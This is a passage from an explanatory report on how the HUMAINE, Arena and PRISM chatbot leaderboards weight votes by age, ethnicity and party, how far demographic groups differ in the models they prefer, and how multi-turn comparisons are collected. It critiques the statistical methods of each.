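If τ is 0.083 for all three traits, a participant's age, ethnicity and party together typically move the lead between two models by about 0.1. For two equal models, that changes the split from 50–50 to about 55–45, excluding ties. The analysts therefore assumed, before seeing any votes, that group differences were probably modest. Strong and consistent differences in the votes can outweigh this prior by making larger values of τ more plausible. If the differences are weak or scattered, τ stays small and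 the adjustments shrink towards zero.

This makes false alarms less likely, but it can also hide real differences, because all 28 models share the same τ for age. If older and younger people agreed about 27 models and strongly disagreed about one, the 27 would keep τ small and the analysis would understate the disagreement about that one. Anyone studying a model designed for children or pensioners, for example, should also look at the raw votes.

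### From groups to a population

The last step is to calculate each model's skill for the whole population. Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments for each trait, weighting every group by its population share *w*, and add the results to the baseline skill:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_g w_g u_{i,g}^{\text{age}} + \sum_g w_g u_{i,g}^{\text{ethnicity}} + \sum_g w_g u_{i,g}^{\text{party}}\right)$$

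Suppose that model A's baseline skill is 0.05 higher than model B's. Age moves the gap by +0.2 among people under 35, by nothing among those aged 35 to 54, and by −0.2 among those aged 55 and over. Ethnicity and party make no difference. After multiplying the age effects by 0.58, we get these invented results:

| Age | Age effect on the gap | A's lead | A's share of votes, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
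| 18–34 | +0.2 | +0.165 | 58.2% |
| 35–54 | 0 | +0.050 | 52.5% |
| 55 and over | −0.2 | −0.065 | 46.7% |

An online community of AI enthusiasts might have 70% of its members in the youngest age group, 25% in the middle and 5% in the oldest. The weighted age effect is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.13. Multiplying this by 0.58 and adding the baseline gives A a lead of about 0.125, which corresponds to 56% of the votes that name a winner.

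A retirement magazine's readers might be 10% young, 30% middle-aged and 60% older. With these shares, the weighted age effect is −0.10 and B leads by about 0.008, so the same votes give a different winner for each of the two populations.

But B's lead is tiny, and with these numbers B comes out ahead only if the share of people aged 55 and over exceeds the share under 35 by more than 43 percentage points. Weighting to the adult population of Britain or the United States could not produce a gap that large. If the gap were 10 points, A would still lead by 0.038.

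The formula averages skills rather than votes, so a group with strong preferences has extra influence. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.2 in skill among 80% of the population and trails by 1 among the rest. A's average lead is −0.04, which puts B first. But if everyone voted, A would win 60% of the votes in the large group and 12% in the small one, or 50.3% overall. This is unlikely to matter in HUMAINE, because the prior makes such a large gap between groups very implausible. In a study with sharper disagreements, it would be safer to calculate each group's vote shares and average those.

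Petrova and colleagues then imagine a tournament in which every model meets each of the 27 others once. A win earns one point and a tie half a point, so the average score is 13.5 and the highest possible is 27. They calculate the scores many times, each time using a different set of skills and adjustments consistent with the votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in 95.6% of these calculations.

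The 95.6% figure accounts for chance in the votes, but it is based on the assumptions that the formula and weights are correct and that participants resemble other people of the same age, ethnicity and political party.

### Separate traits or combinations

Prolific's ready-made political samples have quotas for 30 combinations of age, sex and party in the United States and 70 in Britain. HUMAINE's weights use only the overall share of each age group, ethnic group and party, so they don't account for how many Conservatives are old or how many Democrats are Black.

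This causes no error unless a combination of traits has an effect beyond the sum of their separate adjustments. If the adjustments simply add up, the population average of the sum is the sum of the averages, so the result is the same however the traits are combined.

In a hypothetical population of young and old Democrats and Republicans, young Democrats and old Republicans favour A by 0.2, while young Republicans and old Democrats favour B by 0.2. If a sample has equal numbers from these four groups, A and B are level within each age group and each party, so the adjustments are all zero and the statistical model estimates a tie. But if 40% of the population are young Democrats, 40% are old Republicans and each of the other two groups makes up 10%, A leads in the population by 0.12 and should win about 56% of the votes.

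Petrova and colleagues checked for such combinations, but they used tie rates. For each pair of traits, they predicted the tie rate in every combination by adding the traits' separate effects, then compared it with the actual rate. The combinations accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates. They took the larger figures as a sign that some traits combine in more complex ways.

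Chance alone could produce figures that large. The American table of age by ethnicity has twelve cells, and so eleven independent differences between them. Two belong to age, three to ethnicity and six to combinations of the two. If tie rates varied at random, combinations would account for about six-elevenths of the variation, or 55%, whereas the reported figure is 41%. The same calculation gives between 50% and 63% for the other five tables, and every reported figure is lower than the one expected by chance.

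The individual gaps are not convincing either. In the American tables, predicted and actual tie rates differed by at most 2 percentage points, and the smallest cell had 170 observations. If the true tie rate is 10%, chance typically moves the rate in a cell of that size by 2.3 points. One difference in Britain reached 8.5 points, but some British cells were very small. The cell for Black supporters of Reform UK, for instance, had only 26 observations, and chance typically moves the rate in a cell that small by about 6 points.

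The check therefore gives little reason to worry about combinations, but it is not conclusive, because two groups can call ties equally often and prefer opposite models, as in the imaginary population above. A better test would add terms for combinations to the statistical model and see whether the rankings change. Petrova and colleagues accept that this is feasible for pairs of traits, where a typical cell has 400 to 650 observations, but they left the terms out to keep the results easy to interpret and to avoid fitting noise. For all three traits at once, a typical cell has only 105 observations. However, partial pooling let Wang and colleagues work with an average of two people per cell in the Xbox poll.

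### Traits without a weight

HUMAINE's weights do not include sex or education. Omitting sex is odd, because Prolific uses it in all its ready-made representative samples, and Petrova and colleagues balanced their pilot study of 514 Americans by sex. They say future versions could add gender, education and socioeconomic status.

Education is probably the more serious gap. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares a sample from Prolific with a nationally representative one, both collected in 2024 for a survey about AI and morality. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex, and roughly right on ethnicity and region, but it was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. HUMAINE's party weights should correct some of the liberal lean. The weights correct for education and experience with AI only as far as these correlate with age, ethnicity or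 party.

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.10 among graduates and trails by 0.06 among everyone else, whatever their age, ethnicity or party. If 60% of participants are graduates, A leads by 0.036 in the sample. If only 35% of the population are graduates, B leads by 0.004 in the population. An error of this size could swap neighbouring models in the middle of the table, but displacing a clear leader would take a much stronger link between education and preference.

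The age groups are also wide. The oldest includes everyone aged 55 and over, all with the same weight. If most of Prolific's older participants are in their late fifties and sixties, their preferences will be used to represent those of people in their eighties, who may have far less experience with chatbots.

### Where the party shares come from

Petrova and colleagues describe their weights as census data, but neither the American nor the British census asks about political party. They do not name another source. For its own political samples, Prolific uses 2023 figures from the data company Statista for the United States and 2024 figures from YouGov for Britain. HUMAINE may have used the same figures.

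Party support can change much faster than a country's age or ethnic mix. Reform UK won 14% of the British vote in July 2024 and was leading the national polls a year later, so a weight from 2024 could have been badly out of date by the time the paper appeared. Still, the effect on the ranking should be small. If 15% of the population moves from one party to another, and the two parties' adjustments for a model differ by 0.1, the model's skill changes by less than 0.01. This changes its share of votes against an equally skilled model by less than half a percentage point.

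More importantly, HUMAINE has no party weight for some groups. Prolific's British political sample has one category for the Scottish National Party and another for smaller parties, undecided people and those who do not intend to vote, but HUMAINE has neither. People in these categories could still take part through their age or ethnic group, but the party weights are based on a population in which everyone supports one of five parties. If people with no interest in politics prefer different chatbots, the party weighting will not account for that.

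### Votes from the same person

The statistical model has no term for the individual voter, so it treats ten votes from one person like one vote each from ten similar people, even though one person's votes reflect the same tastes.

In the data that Prolific analysed for its June 2026 report, 9,681 people had made two or more comparisons, and 2,386 of them had made at least five. The other 14,000 or so people cast at most one vote each, so at least 71% of the 48,864 votes with a winner came from people who had made two or more comparisons.

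The loss of precision depends on how similar each person's votes are. Suppose 12,000 people make two comparisons each, and the correlation between one person's two results is 0.1, after allowing for the strength of the models. The 24,000 comparisons then contain as much information as about 21,800 (24,000/1.1) comparisons from separate people. Even with a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 18,500. Prolific found that a person's earlier judgments barely helped to predict which model they would pick next, so the correlation is probably low.

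This omission should therefore not change the overall ranking, but should make its margins of error slightly too narrow. Results for small groups are more vulnerable, since a few dozen frequent participants could cast a large share of a group's votes. The usual remedy is to give each participant a personal adjustment for each language model and shrink it towards zero, as the statistical model already does for groups. A simpler check would be to keep one randomly chosen comparison per person and see whether the ranking changes.

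### Prolific's commercial interest

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work for Prolific, which sells researchers and companies access to its participants. A finding that rankings depend on carefully recruited groups is good for that business. Prolific also uses HUMAINE to advertise. Its website presents the benchmark next to an offer of custom evaluations, and Sinha writes that the company is applying what it learned to customers' AI training and evaluation projects.

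Prolific, like Arena, has customers among the developers it ranks. Its page advertising representative samples lists Google first among the institutions that trust it, and Google's model ranked first in HUMAINE. There is no sign that the business relationship influenced the result. Participants did not know which models they were talking to, and Arena's voters have also put Google's models at or near the top.

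Petrova and colleagues released the votes together with each participant's age, ethnicity, party and country, so outsiders can fit a different statistical model or try other weights. Prolific keeps the conversations private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes it harder to tell whether two groups disagreed about the same kind of answer or had asked about different things.

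## How much demographic groups differ in the models they prefer

HUMAINE's participants disagreed more by age than by political party or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues ranked the 28 models separately for each demographic group and measured each model's *rank shift*, the number of places between its rank in that group and its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for supporters of different parties and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

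Their main example is Magistral Medium, which the French company Mistral released in June 2025. It ranked first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons under 35, but fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the older age groups of both countries. Both models are now old. By June 2026 Prolific was ranking 51 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had dropped to fifth.

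An average shift of 2.8 places still leaves a lot of agreement, since two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by 9.3 places on average. If the shifts roughly follow a bell curve, an average of 2.8 means a correlation of about 0.9 between a group's ranking and the overall one, and an average of 1.3 means about 0.98. The launch post, *HUMAINE*, concluded that the differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

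That post also reported more disagreement between ethnic groups than between supporters of different parties, but the final paper reported the reverse. The two analyses differ by only one model and about 12% in the number of comparisons, so the difference between 1.3 and 1.5 is probably too small to mean anything.

### Older people call more ties

When choosing an overall winner, participants under 35 called a tie in 9.7% of comparisons, and those aged 55 and over in 12.5%. With roughly 8,000 comparisons in each age bracket, chance would typically move this difference by about half a point, so the difference is almost certainly real.

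The increase in ties with age is small, since older people still picked a winner in seven of eight comparisons. It was larger for task performance and reasoning, where ties rose from 32% to 39%. On communication style, every age group called ties in 17% to 20% of comparisons. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people may have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should be able to do. Older people may also have asked for things that most models do equally well, such as simple information. We can't infer from either explanation which models older people prefer.

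Combinations of traits accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates, no more than chance would produce. The 7% was for age and party in the United States. Random tie rates would have given about 50%, so the low figure is consistent with a real age effect.

Forty-seven percent of the groups defined by combining age, ethnicity and party had fewer than 100 observations. For a group with 100 observations and a 10% tie rate, the sampling error is typically 3 percentage points, which is as large as the difference in tie rate between the youngest and oldest participants.

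### How far chance moves a rank

The average rank shift would be above zero even if every group had identical tastes. Chance variation in each group's votes moves some models up and others down, and the average ignores the direction of these moves, so they don't cancel out.

The size of this effect depends on how many votes each group cast. Petrova and colleagues report 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group. With 28 models and two per comparison, each model appears about 130 to 190 times, and its share of wins has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Those figures probably count conversations, in which case each group's own tournament had half as many comparisons and the error is larger. But the final analysis pooled votes from all the tournaments, so each of the six age groups had about 4,000 comparisons on average.

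The next table shows what to expect if all groups agree perfectly and the models' true win shares are spread evenly from 30% to 70%, which puts neighbouring models 1.5 points apart. This spread is invented. The last column is for a model in the middle of the ranking.

| Comparisons in the group | Appearances per model | Standard error of a win share | Average rank shift from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
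| 1,100 | 79 | 5.6 points | 3.3 places |
| 2,200 | 157 | 4.0 points | 2.4 places |
| 4,000 | 286 | 3.0 points | 1.8 places |

An error of 4 points is enough to move a model two or three places in the ranking, and the scores of neighbouring models also contain errors. If HUMAINE had ranked models by each group's raw win shares, chance could therefore explain most of a 2.8-place shift.

HUMAINE's group rankings use partial pooling, which would give every age group nearly the same ranking if the votes showed no consistent age differences. An average shift of 2.8 places after pooling is therefore better evidence of real disagreement between age groups than the same shift in rankings based on raw win shares would be.

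Partial pooling does not remove all the chance variation. Suppose age typically changes a model's win share by 3 points, and the standard error is also 3 points. The best estimate is then half of each observed difference, and half of the variation in those estimates still comes from chance. Many lower-ranked models are also so close together that a tiny adjustment can change their order.

Pooling can also exaggerate the contrast between age and the other traits. It shrinks the estimates for each trait by a different amount, and it shrinks weak differences proportionally more than strong ones. If age effects were really one and a half times as large as ethnic effects, they could appear twice as large in the estimates.

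The Magistral drop appeared in two countries, with different participants, which strengthens the evidence. But Petrova and colleagues chose this example from 28 models after seeing the results, and with so many models, one could show a similar pattern by chance.

### Shuffling the labels

Analysts could measure the effect of chance by randomly shuffling the age labels among participants from the same country, leaving every vote unchanged. The shuffled groups would be the same sizes as the real age groups, but their members would have no more in common than any other random group. The analysts would then refit the statistical model, calculate the average rank shift, and repeat the process several hundred times. If nearly all the shuffled results were well below 2.8 places, chance would be a poor explanation for the age differences.

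Petrova and colleagues report neither this test nor a margin of error for the rank shifts. The leaderboard's "consistency score" is no substitute, because it assigns 100 to the model whose results vary least between groups without accounting for how much variation chance would produce.

Each shuffle should give all of one person's votes the same label, because they reflect the same tastes. Prolific could shuffle by person, but the released data has no ID linking one person's votes, so an outsider would have to shuffle votes separately and would slightly underestimate the effect of chance.

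Shuffling would not explain why age groups differ. Participants chose their own topics, so older people might rank Magistral lower because they asked it different questions. HUMAINE also released a topic label for each conversation, so analysts could compare age groups within topics such as health or cooking. This would help, but two people who ask about health can still ask very different questions.

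### Many people judging the same conversation

Researchers can remove differences in topic by asking everyone to judge the same material. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, such as whether it contained misinformation or unfair bias, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

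Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 called just over 60% of conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest.

Because everyone rates every conversation, this design shows clearly how people differ on a given one, but it also limits how many people a study can afford to include. The 104 raters included 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. Adding more conversations would measure these people's views more precisely, but the study would still rely on 25 people to represent all white Americans.

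In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used the shuffling test on these ratings. They measured how well members of a group agreed with one another and divided this by how well they agreed with raters outside it. A ratio of 1 means membership makes no difference. They then shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times to see which ratios were too extreme to be due to chance.

Most ratios of agreement within a group to agreement with people outside it were close to 1. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Latino raters scored 0.215 with one another and 0.189 with other people, a ratio of 1.14. Members of Generation Z, the youngest group, scored 0.166 with one another and 0.172 with everyone else, so they did not agree more with people their own age. Agreement was low everywhere, so people disagreed a great deal even within their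 own group.

Ethnicity was the only trait with significant differences on its own. Running many tests will produce some significant results by chance, and after correcting for this, two results in the main analysis remained significant. White men agreed unusually well with one another relative to their agreement with others, and Latino women agreed unusually well with people outside their group. The white men called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. Both groups were small, with only nine white men and 12 Latino women.

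Prabhakaran and colleagues found clearer group differences in a second dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were. Six of the eight world regions had ratios significantly above 1 before correction for multiple tests, and three (North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa) still did after correction. The larger number of raters made differences easier to detect, but the wider range of countries may also have contributed. HUMAINE's small shifts between American and British groups are therefore weak evidence of how people in India or Nigeria would rank the same models.

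Another analysis of the safety ratings, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), combined both sets of conversations, with 252 raters in total. It found little effect of ethnicity or gender alone but larger effects of the two together. For example, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. It also found a strong effect of age, but its results and discussion sections give opposite directions for it.

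In the same analysis, demographics added little once the statistical model accounted for individual raters, because the adjustments for individuals already captured most of what their demographic groups could explain. A model with only a separate adjustment for each rater and each conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%.

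Safety ratings are also an imperfect guide to how groups rank chatbots. If one group is stricter than another about every answer, it will rate all models as less safe but may still rank them in the same order. The rankings will differ only if the group is stricter about a kind of answer that some models give more often than others.

### Predicting one person's judgement

Many studies have measured how well demographic traits predict individual ratings of text. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated how much of the variation in people's answers the known traits explained in each of ten sets of ratings, after allowing for differences between the texts. For comparison, they applied the same method to a survey about the 2012 US presidential election.

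| What people answered | Traits | Variation explained by the traits |
|---|---|---|
| How polite is this email? | Demographics | 1.4% |
| How offensive is this Reddit comment? | Demographics | 2.9% |
| Is this post ironic? | Demographics, in five countries | 9.1% |
| How toxic is this comment? | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% |
| Whom did you vote for? | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 71.9% |

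The contrast with voting helps explain why weighting by such traits worked so well in the Xbox poll. The lowest figure in the ten sets was 0.5%, for volunteers from 87 countries who judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable.

These percentages are low partly because much of the variation comes from the texts. Almost everyone will rate a friendly email as more polite than an insulting one, and no fact about the reader can explain that difference. In the email data, texts and traits together explained 45.4% of the variation. If we leave out what the texts explained, demographics still account for only a small share, about 2.5% of the remaining variation compared with 1.4% of the total.

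In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help predict whether a particular person will call a comment toxic. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They trained a language model on ratings from 5,002 Americans, with a separate component for each person. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared it with one shared by randomly shuffled groups.

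The real groups were no better than the random ones. For women's ratings, the average accuracy score was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. None of the differences between real and random groups was statistically significant.

But this was a demanding test for demographics, because the program already had about 17 ratings from each person. If those ratings show that someone is easily offended, knowing their age may add nothing. Age could still help predict the ratings of people for whom the program has no earlier ratings, as when an organiser recruits new participants.

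*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) challenges the result for another reason. Orlikowski and colleagues tested one trait at a time, while the newer paper found that combinations of traits contributed substantially. This is plausible because being a young woman may matter in ways that age and gender separately do not. However, a combination of many traits may describe only one or two people in a dataset. A program could then learn those people's habits rather than their group's, so the best test is whether it can predict the ratings of people it has not seen.

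In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters judged how harmful various requests to an AI were and reported their demographics, psychological traits and online experiences. Ten of 13 traits were statistically significant predictors, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Allowing traits to interact raised this to 6.9%. Most of the variation came from differences between the prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain.

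Small groups remain a problem even when researchers combine datasets. *Beyond Demographics*, a 2025 follow-up by Orlikowski and others, merged five sets of ratings and put gender, age, race and education into common categories. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) used three of the five tasks to compare how different groups judge the same texts, but dropped categories with too few people to give stable results.

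### What the "about 1%" figure measures

Prolific reached a similar conclusion about its own participants in June 2026. According to the summary of its report, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. In the body of the report, that figure is for how much participants write in their optional comments, which Prolific uses as a measure of engagement, not for which models they choose.

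The report's evidence about judgement is a different statistic. Prolific sorted votes by how the answers on four separate qualities, such as style and task performance, related to the overall choice:

| Type of vote | Share of votes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | about 42% | The overall winner also won on the separate qualities, with at most one tie |
| Focus | about 41% | The winner was better on some qualities and tied on others |
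| Flip | about 17% | The loser was better on at least one quality |

It then measured the association between these types and demographic groups with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and got about 0.05. Prolific reports that each type's share of a group's votes differed from the average by only about a percentage point. For example, if 42% of all votes are sweeps, the figure might be 43% among older people.

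This is good evidence that demographics reveal little about how people reach a decision. It is much weaker evidence about which model they choose, because two groups can have the same number of sweeps but for different models. Prolific also describes the 1% as a limit on predicting how someone will vote, but the report does not include a calculation of that limit.

### How a small tilt moves a ranking

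Even if demographics explained only 1% of the variation in votes, groups could rank the models very differently. Suppose model A wins 55% of its comparisons in one group and 45% in another group of the same size. Knowing someone's group then explains 1% of the variation in whether they choose A. If we guess that everyone in the first group will choose A and everyone in the second will not, we will be right only 55% of the time. But a 10-point difference in win share is large for a leaderboard.

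The next table uses 51 models, the number in Prolific's report. Their win shares are spread evenly from 30% to 70%, so adjacent models are 0.8 percentage points apart. Only model A's popularity differs between the groups.

| A's win share in each group | Variation explained by group | Correct guesses | Difference in A's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2% and 48.8% | 0.06% | 51.2% | 3 places |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.25% | 52.5% | about 6 places |
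| 55% and 45% | 1% | 55% | about 12 places |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 60% | 25 places |

Prolific found that some models ranked differently in the United States and Britain. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship model, all from Chinese developers, ranked three to four places higher in the United States. Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's GPT chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. Prolific describes the models that did better in the United States as strong on substance and those that did better in Britain as strong on style, and explains that small individual differences can add up across thousands of people.

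The arithmetic supports that explanation, but it also shows how hard such differences are to measure. With 50,769 votes and 51 models, each model appears about 2,000 times, or about 1,000 times per country. The difference between a model's American and British win shares then has a standard error of about 2.2 points. That equals almost three places in the table, so chance could easily produce a three-place gap for a single model.

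Several related models moved in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of a real difference than one model's rank. But Prolific gives no margin of error for the pattern, and it may have noticed the contrast between substance and style only after seeing the results. Prolific could test whether the contrast holds by predicting, before it collects votes, which new models will do better in each country.

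Some independent evidence supports the idea that groups respond to differences in style. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found significant differences between demographic groups in which model-written answers to dilemmas they preferred, and identified features, such as tentative phrasing, that predicted these differences. If some models hedge more than others, a group that dislikes hedging will tend to rank those models lower. The effect may be stronger for moral dilemmas than for the requests for information that make up most of HUMAINE's conversations.

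For an organiser, the purpose of the ranking matters more than the size of the difference in preference between groups. A company choosing one chatbot for Britain should care about a small but real British preference because it will affect many customers, but it can almost ignore that preference when choosing for a single British customer.

### Judgement archetypes cannot replace recruitment groups

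Prolific believes that judgement style explains disagreement better than demographics do. It divides sweeps, focuses and flips into about 15 finer patterns, or *archetypes*. For the pairs of models with the most comparisons, a model's win share differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between archetypes, far more than between demographic groups.

That comparison is unfair to demographics, because an archetype is calculated from the vote itself. Suppose model A writes more pleasantly and model B is more accurate, and that in 100 votes, people choose on style 60 times and on accuracy 40 times. A wins 45 of the 60 style votes (75%) and 14 of the 40 accuracy votes (35%). The 40-point difference reflects what A is good at. The same participants could have cast both kinds of vote, so the difference isn't evidence that there are two kinds of people.

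Prolific accepts that organisers cannot recruit by archetype. An organiser can invite 500 people over 55 because their age is known in advance, but nobody has an archetype until they have voted. There are also no population figures for weighting by archetype, because no census records how people compare chatbots.

People are somewhat consistent in the archetypes they produce. Among the 9,681 participants with at least two comparisons, those who had produced an archetype once were on average 2.7 times as likely to produce it again as would be expected by chance. With 15 equally common archetypes, this would raise the probability of a repeat from about 7% to 18%, so people would still produce a different archetype more than four times out of five.

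Prolific also sorted the 2,386 participants with at least five comparisons into five types of evaluator. About 40% were "Selective Reasoners", whose decisions tended to depend on a few qualities, and about 27% were "Decisive Sweepers". These participants were only a tenth of all participants and returned more often than the rest, so the proportions may differ among people who took part once.

A fairer test would assign people to types using their first few comparisons, then check whether the types rank models differently in later ones. This would avoid using the same votes to define the types and to compare them. It would need many more votes per person, because 51 models form 1,275 possible pairs.

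Prolific is instead inviting participants back to answer questions about their psychology, their attitudes to AI and how they make decisions. If the answers predict judgement style, organisers could use them to recruit people before voting starts. Prolific has set a modest target of beating an association of about 0.1 for demographics. It expects the answers to predict how readily people name a winner, but not which model they pick.

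That low expectation comes from attempts to predict individual votes in HUMAINE, where adding information about the person barely helped. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2026) had more success with the Community Alignment data, where learning how much weight each annotator gave to different features of an answer improved the predictions. Those annotators made about 65 comparisons each, while HUMAINE's participants averaged about two votes that picked a winner. The Community Alignment answers were also deliberately varied, which made differences in taste easier to see. HUMAINE may therefore have missed real differences in personal taste because it had too few votes per person and its answers were too similar.

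## How multi-turn conversations and ratings are collected

In ordinary use, people reply to what a chatbot has just written, so two models that answer differently soon end up in different conversations, which makes the models hard to compare. Arena, PRISM and HUMAINE each handle this differently, and each method can favour some models over others, regardless of who participates.

### Three formats

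In this table, a turn is one message from the participant together with the answers to it.

| | Arena | PRISM | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that answer the first message | Two | Up to four | Two |
| Who answers later messages | Both models | The best-rated model, twice | Both models |
| Minimum length | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns |
| Typical length | 1.3 turns (average, to January 2024) | 3.4 turns (average) | 6 turns (median) |
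| When people judge | Whenever they like | After every turn | At the end |
| What they give | One vote | A slider rating for each answer | Answers to five questions |

Arena's visitors can vote as soon as they have read the first two answers, and most do. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. After the site's redesign in late May, only 17.8% of conversations had more than one turn when the visitor first voted.

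Since the redesign, visitors can also continue the conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as the conversation so far. After a tie or a vote of "both are bad", each new model gets the answer from its own side of the screen. About 30% of votes came from these continuations, and one session ran to 118 votes. Including first votes cast after longer conversations, roughly 40% of votes were on an answer that followed earlier messages.

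In PRISM, only the model with the highest rating after the first turn continued the conversation, with ties broken at random. From then on it answered every message twice, and the participant rated both answers. Kirk and colleagues required at least one more turn and asked people to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten turns, but two was the most common. They told the models to write about 50 words, and a separate hard limit cut some answers off.

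In HUMAINE, participants type into a single text box that sends each message to both models, and they see the five questions only after the third turn. The median of six turns is twice the minimum, unless it counts the models' replies as separate turns, in which case the typical participant stopped as soon as the questions appeared.

HUMAINE shows answers word by word, so participants can see which model is faster. PRISM showed only complete answers and dropped any model that took more than 30 seconds. A fast model could therefore gain votes for its speed in HUMAINE, while PRISM mostly hid differences in speed.

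### One dinner, three formats

Suppose someone asks what to cook for six people, one of them vegetarian. Model A returns a recipe for mushroom lasagne, while Model B returns questions about whether anyone avoids dairy and how much time the cook has.

If an Arena visitor asks for a recipe and model A suggests lasagne while model B asks a question first, the visitor may vote for A without giving B a chance to use the reply. If the visitor then asks whether the lasagne will freeze, two new models, C and D, answer as though they had suggested it. The second vote reflects how well C and D continue from A's answer, which may differ from how well they continue from their own. Visitors who keep talking before their first vote often could not decide between the answers, so Arena's longer first battles probably contain a disproportionate number of closely matched answers.

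In HUMAINE, the participant must send at least two more messages to both models after the first. Suppose the participant asks what to cook, and model A suggests lasagne while model B asks about dietary restrictions and time. "No dairy, and I have an hour" answers B's question, but A will take it as a complaint about the lasagne. "Can I freeze it?" makes sense to A but not to B, which hasn't suggested a dish yet. The participant may settle for a message that suits both, such as a request for a dessert, but that reveals little about how well either model builds on its own answer.

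Petrova and colleagues chose the shared text box so that participants would compare the models in identical contexts. The contexts are identical only for the first message. After that, both models still receive the same messages from the participant, but each model's context also includes its own earlier answers.

In PRISM, two more models, C and D, also reply. C proposes a curry and D lists ten dishes. The participant gives A 80 points, D 72, C 70 and B 45. Only A continues, and it gives two replies to the question about freezing. This follow-up is as natural as in everyday use because it responds to one answer. But the data don't show what B would have suggested for a cook with an hour and no dairy.

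PRISM's ranking of models therefore uses only ratings of first-turn answers, even though every conversation has at least two turns. About 38,000 of PRISM's 68,371 rated answers come from later turns, where all the answers being compared are from the same model. Those ratings could help train a model, but they can't be used to rank it against others. Average ratings rose after the first turn because the worse-rated models had dropped out, so the rise doesn't mean that models improved as the conversation went on.

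Choosing at random which model continues the conversation would fix part of this. Some participants would have to continue with a model they disliked, but the ratings would show which models recover from a poor start. Random choice would also remove the incentive to give a bad model the top rating just to keep talking to it. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some people did this because an offensive or controversial model was more fun to talk to.

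The remaining option is to let people hold a separate conversation with each model. Model A might suggest a lasagne and model B a Thai menu, and the participant might then prefer B because they like Thai food. These chance differences average out with enough conversations, but that takes many more participants.

All three formats can disadvantage a model that asks a question before answering, and the risk is greatest where people judge the first turn. PRISM's participants gave higher ratings, other things being equal, to answers that ended in a question mark. However, the example Kirk and colleagues give is an offer to say more, made after the person has received an answer.

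### Choosing a topic

PRISM asked each participant for two conversations of each of three types. The participant picked the type before writing the first message.

| Type | Instruction | Topics that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Talk about anything | Popular culture, recipes, travel |
| Values | Talk about something important to you | Relationships, job searches, religion |
| Controversy | Talk about something that divides people where you live | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, Israel and Palestine, abortion |

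Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, although 30% fitted none of them. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the type of conversation. The instructions led participants to raise subjects on which people disagree, as the researchers intended, but they also made the conversations less like everyday use.

People's backgrounds had a smaller influence. Older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from almost anywhere else. After adjusting for the type of conversation, 73 of 638 possible links between a trait and a topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about six expected by chance. But traits and conversation type together explained an average of only 3% of the variation in whether a message belonged to a given topic, so most of the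 variety in topics lies within groups.

*HUMAINE* invited participants to choose any topic, problem or question relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. Prolific hoped that people would give better feedback on subjects they knew well. But 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, and people who ask for information often can't tell whether the answer is right, though they can still judge whether the explanation is clear.

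People choose their own topics in both HUMAINE and Arena, but the mix of topics differs. About a quarter of Arena's prompts in mid-2025 involved coding, while technical assistance made up 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations. The categories don't match exactly, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap. The topics therefore also depend on who takes part and why.

When participants choose what to ask, different pairs of models almost never get the same prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the 2025 data, notes this pattern. It matters little when a pair has thousands of votes, because easy and hard prompts balance out. But HUMAINE averages 63 comparisons per pair, so a run of medical questions could noticeably help one of the models.

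HUMAINE could measure the effect of topic within the same group of people, as PRISM did, by asking each person for one conversation on a topic they choose and one on an assigned topic.

### Sliders and three-way questions

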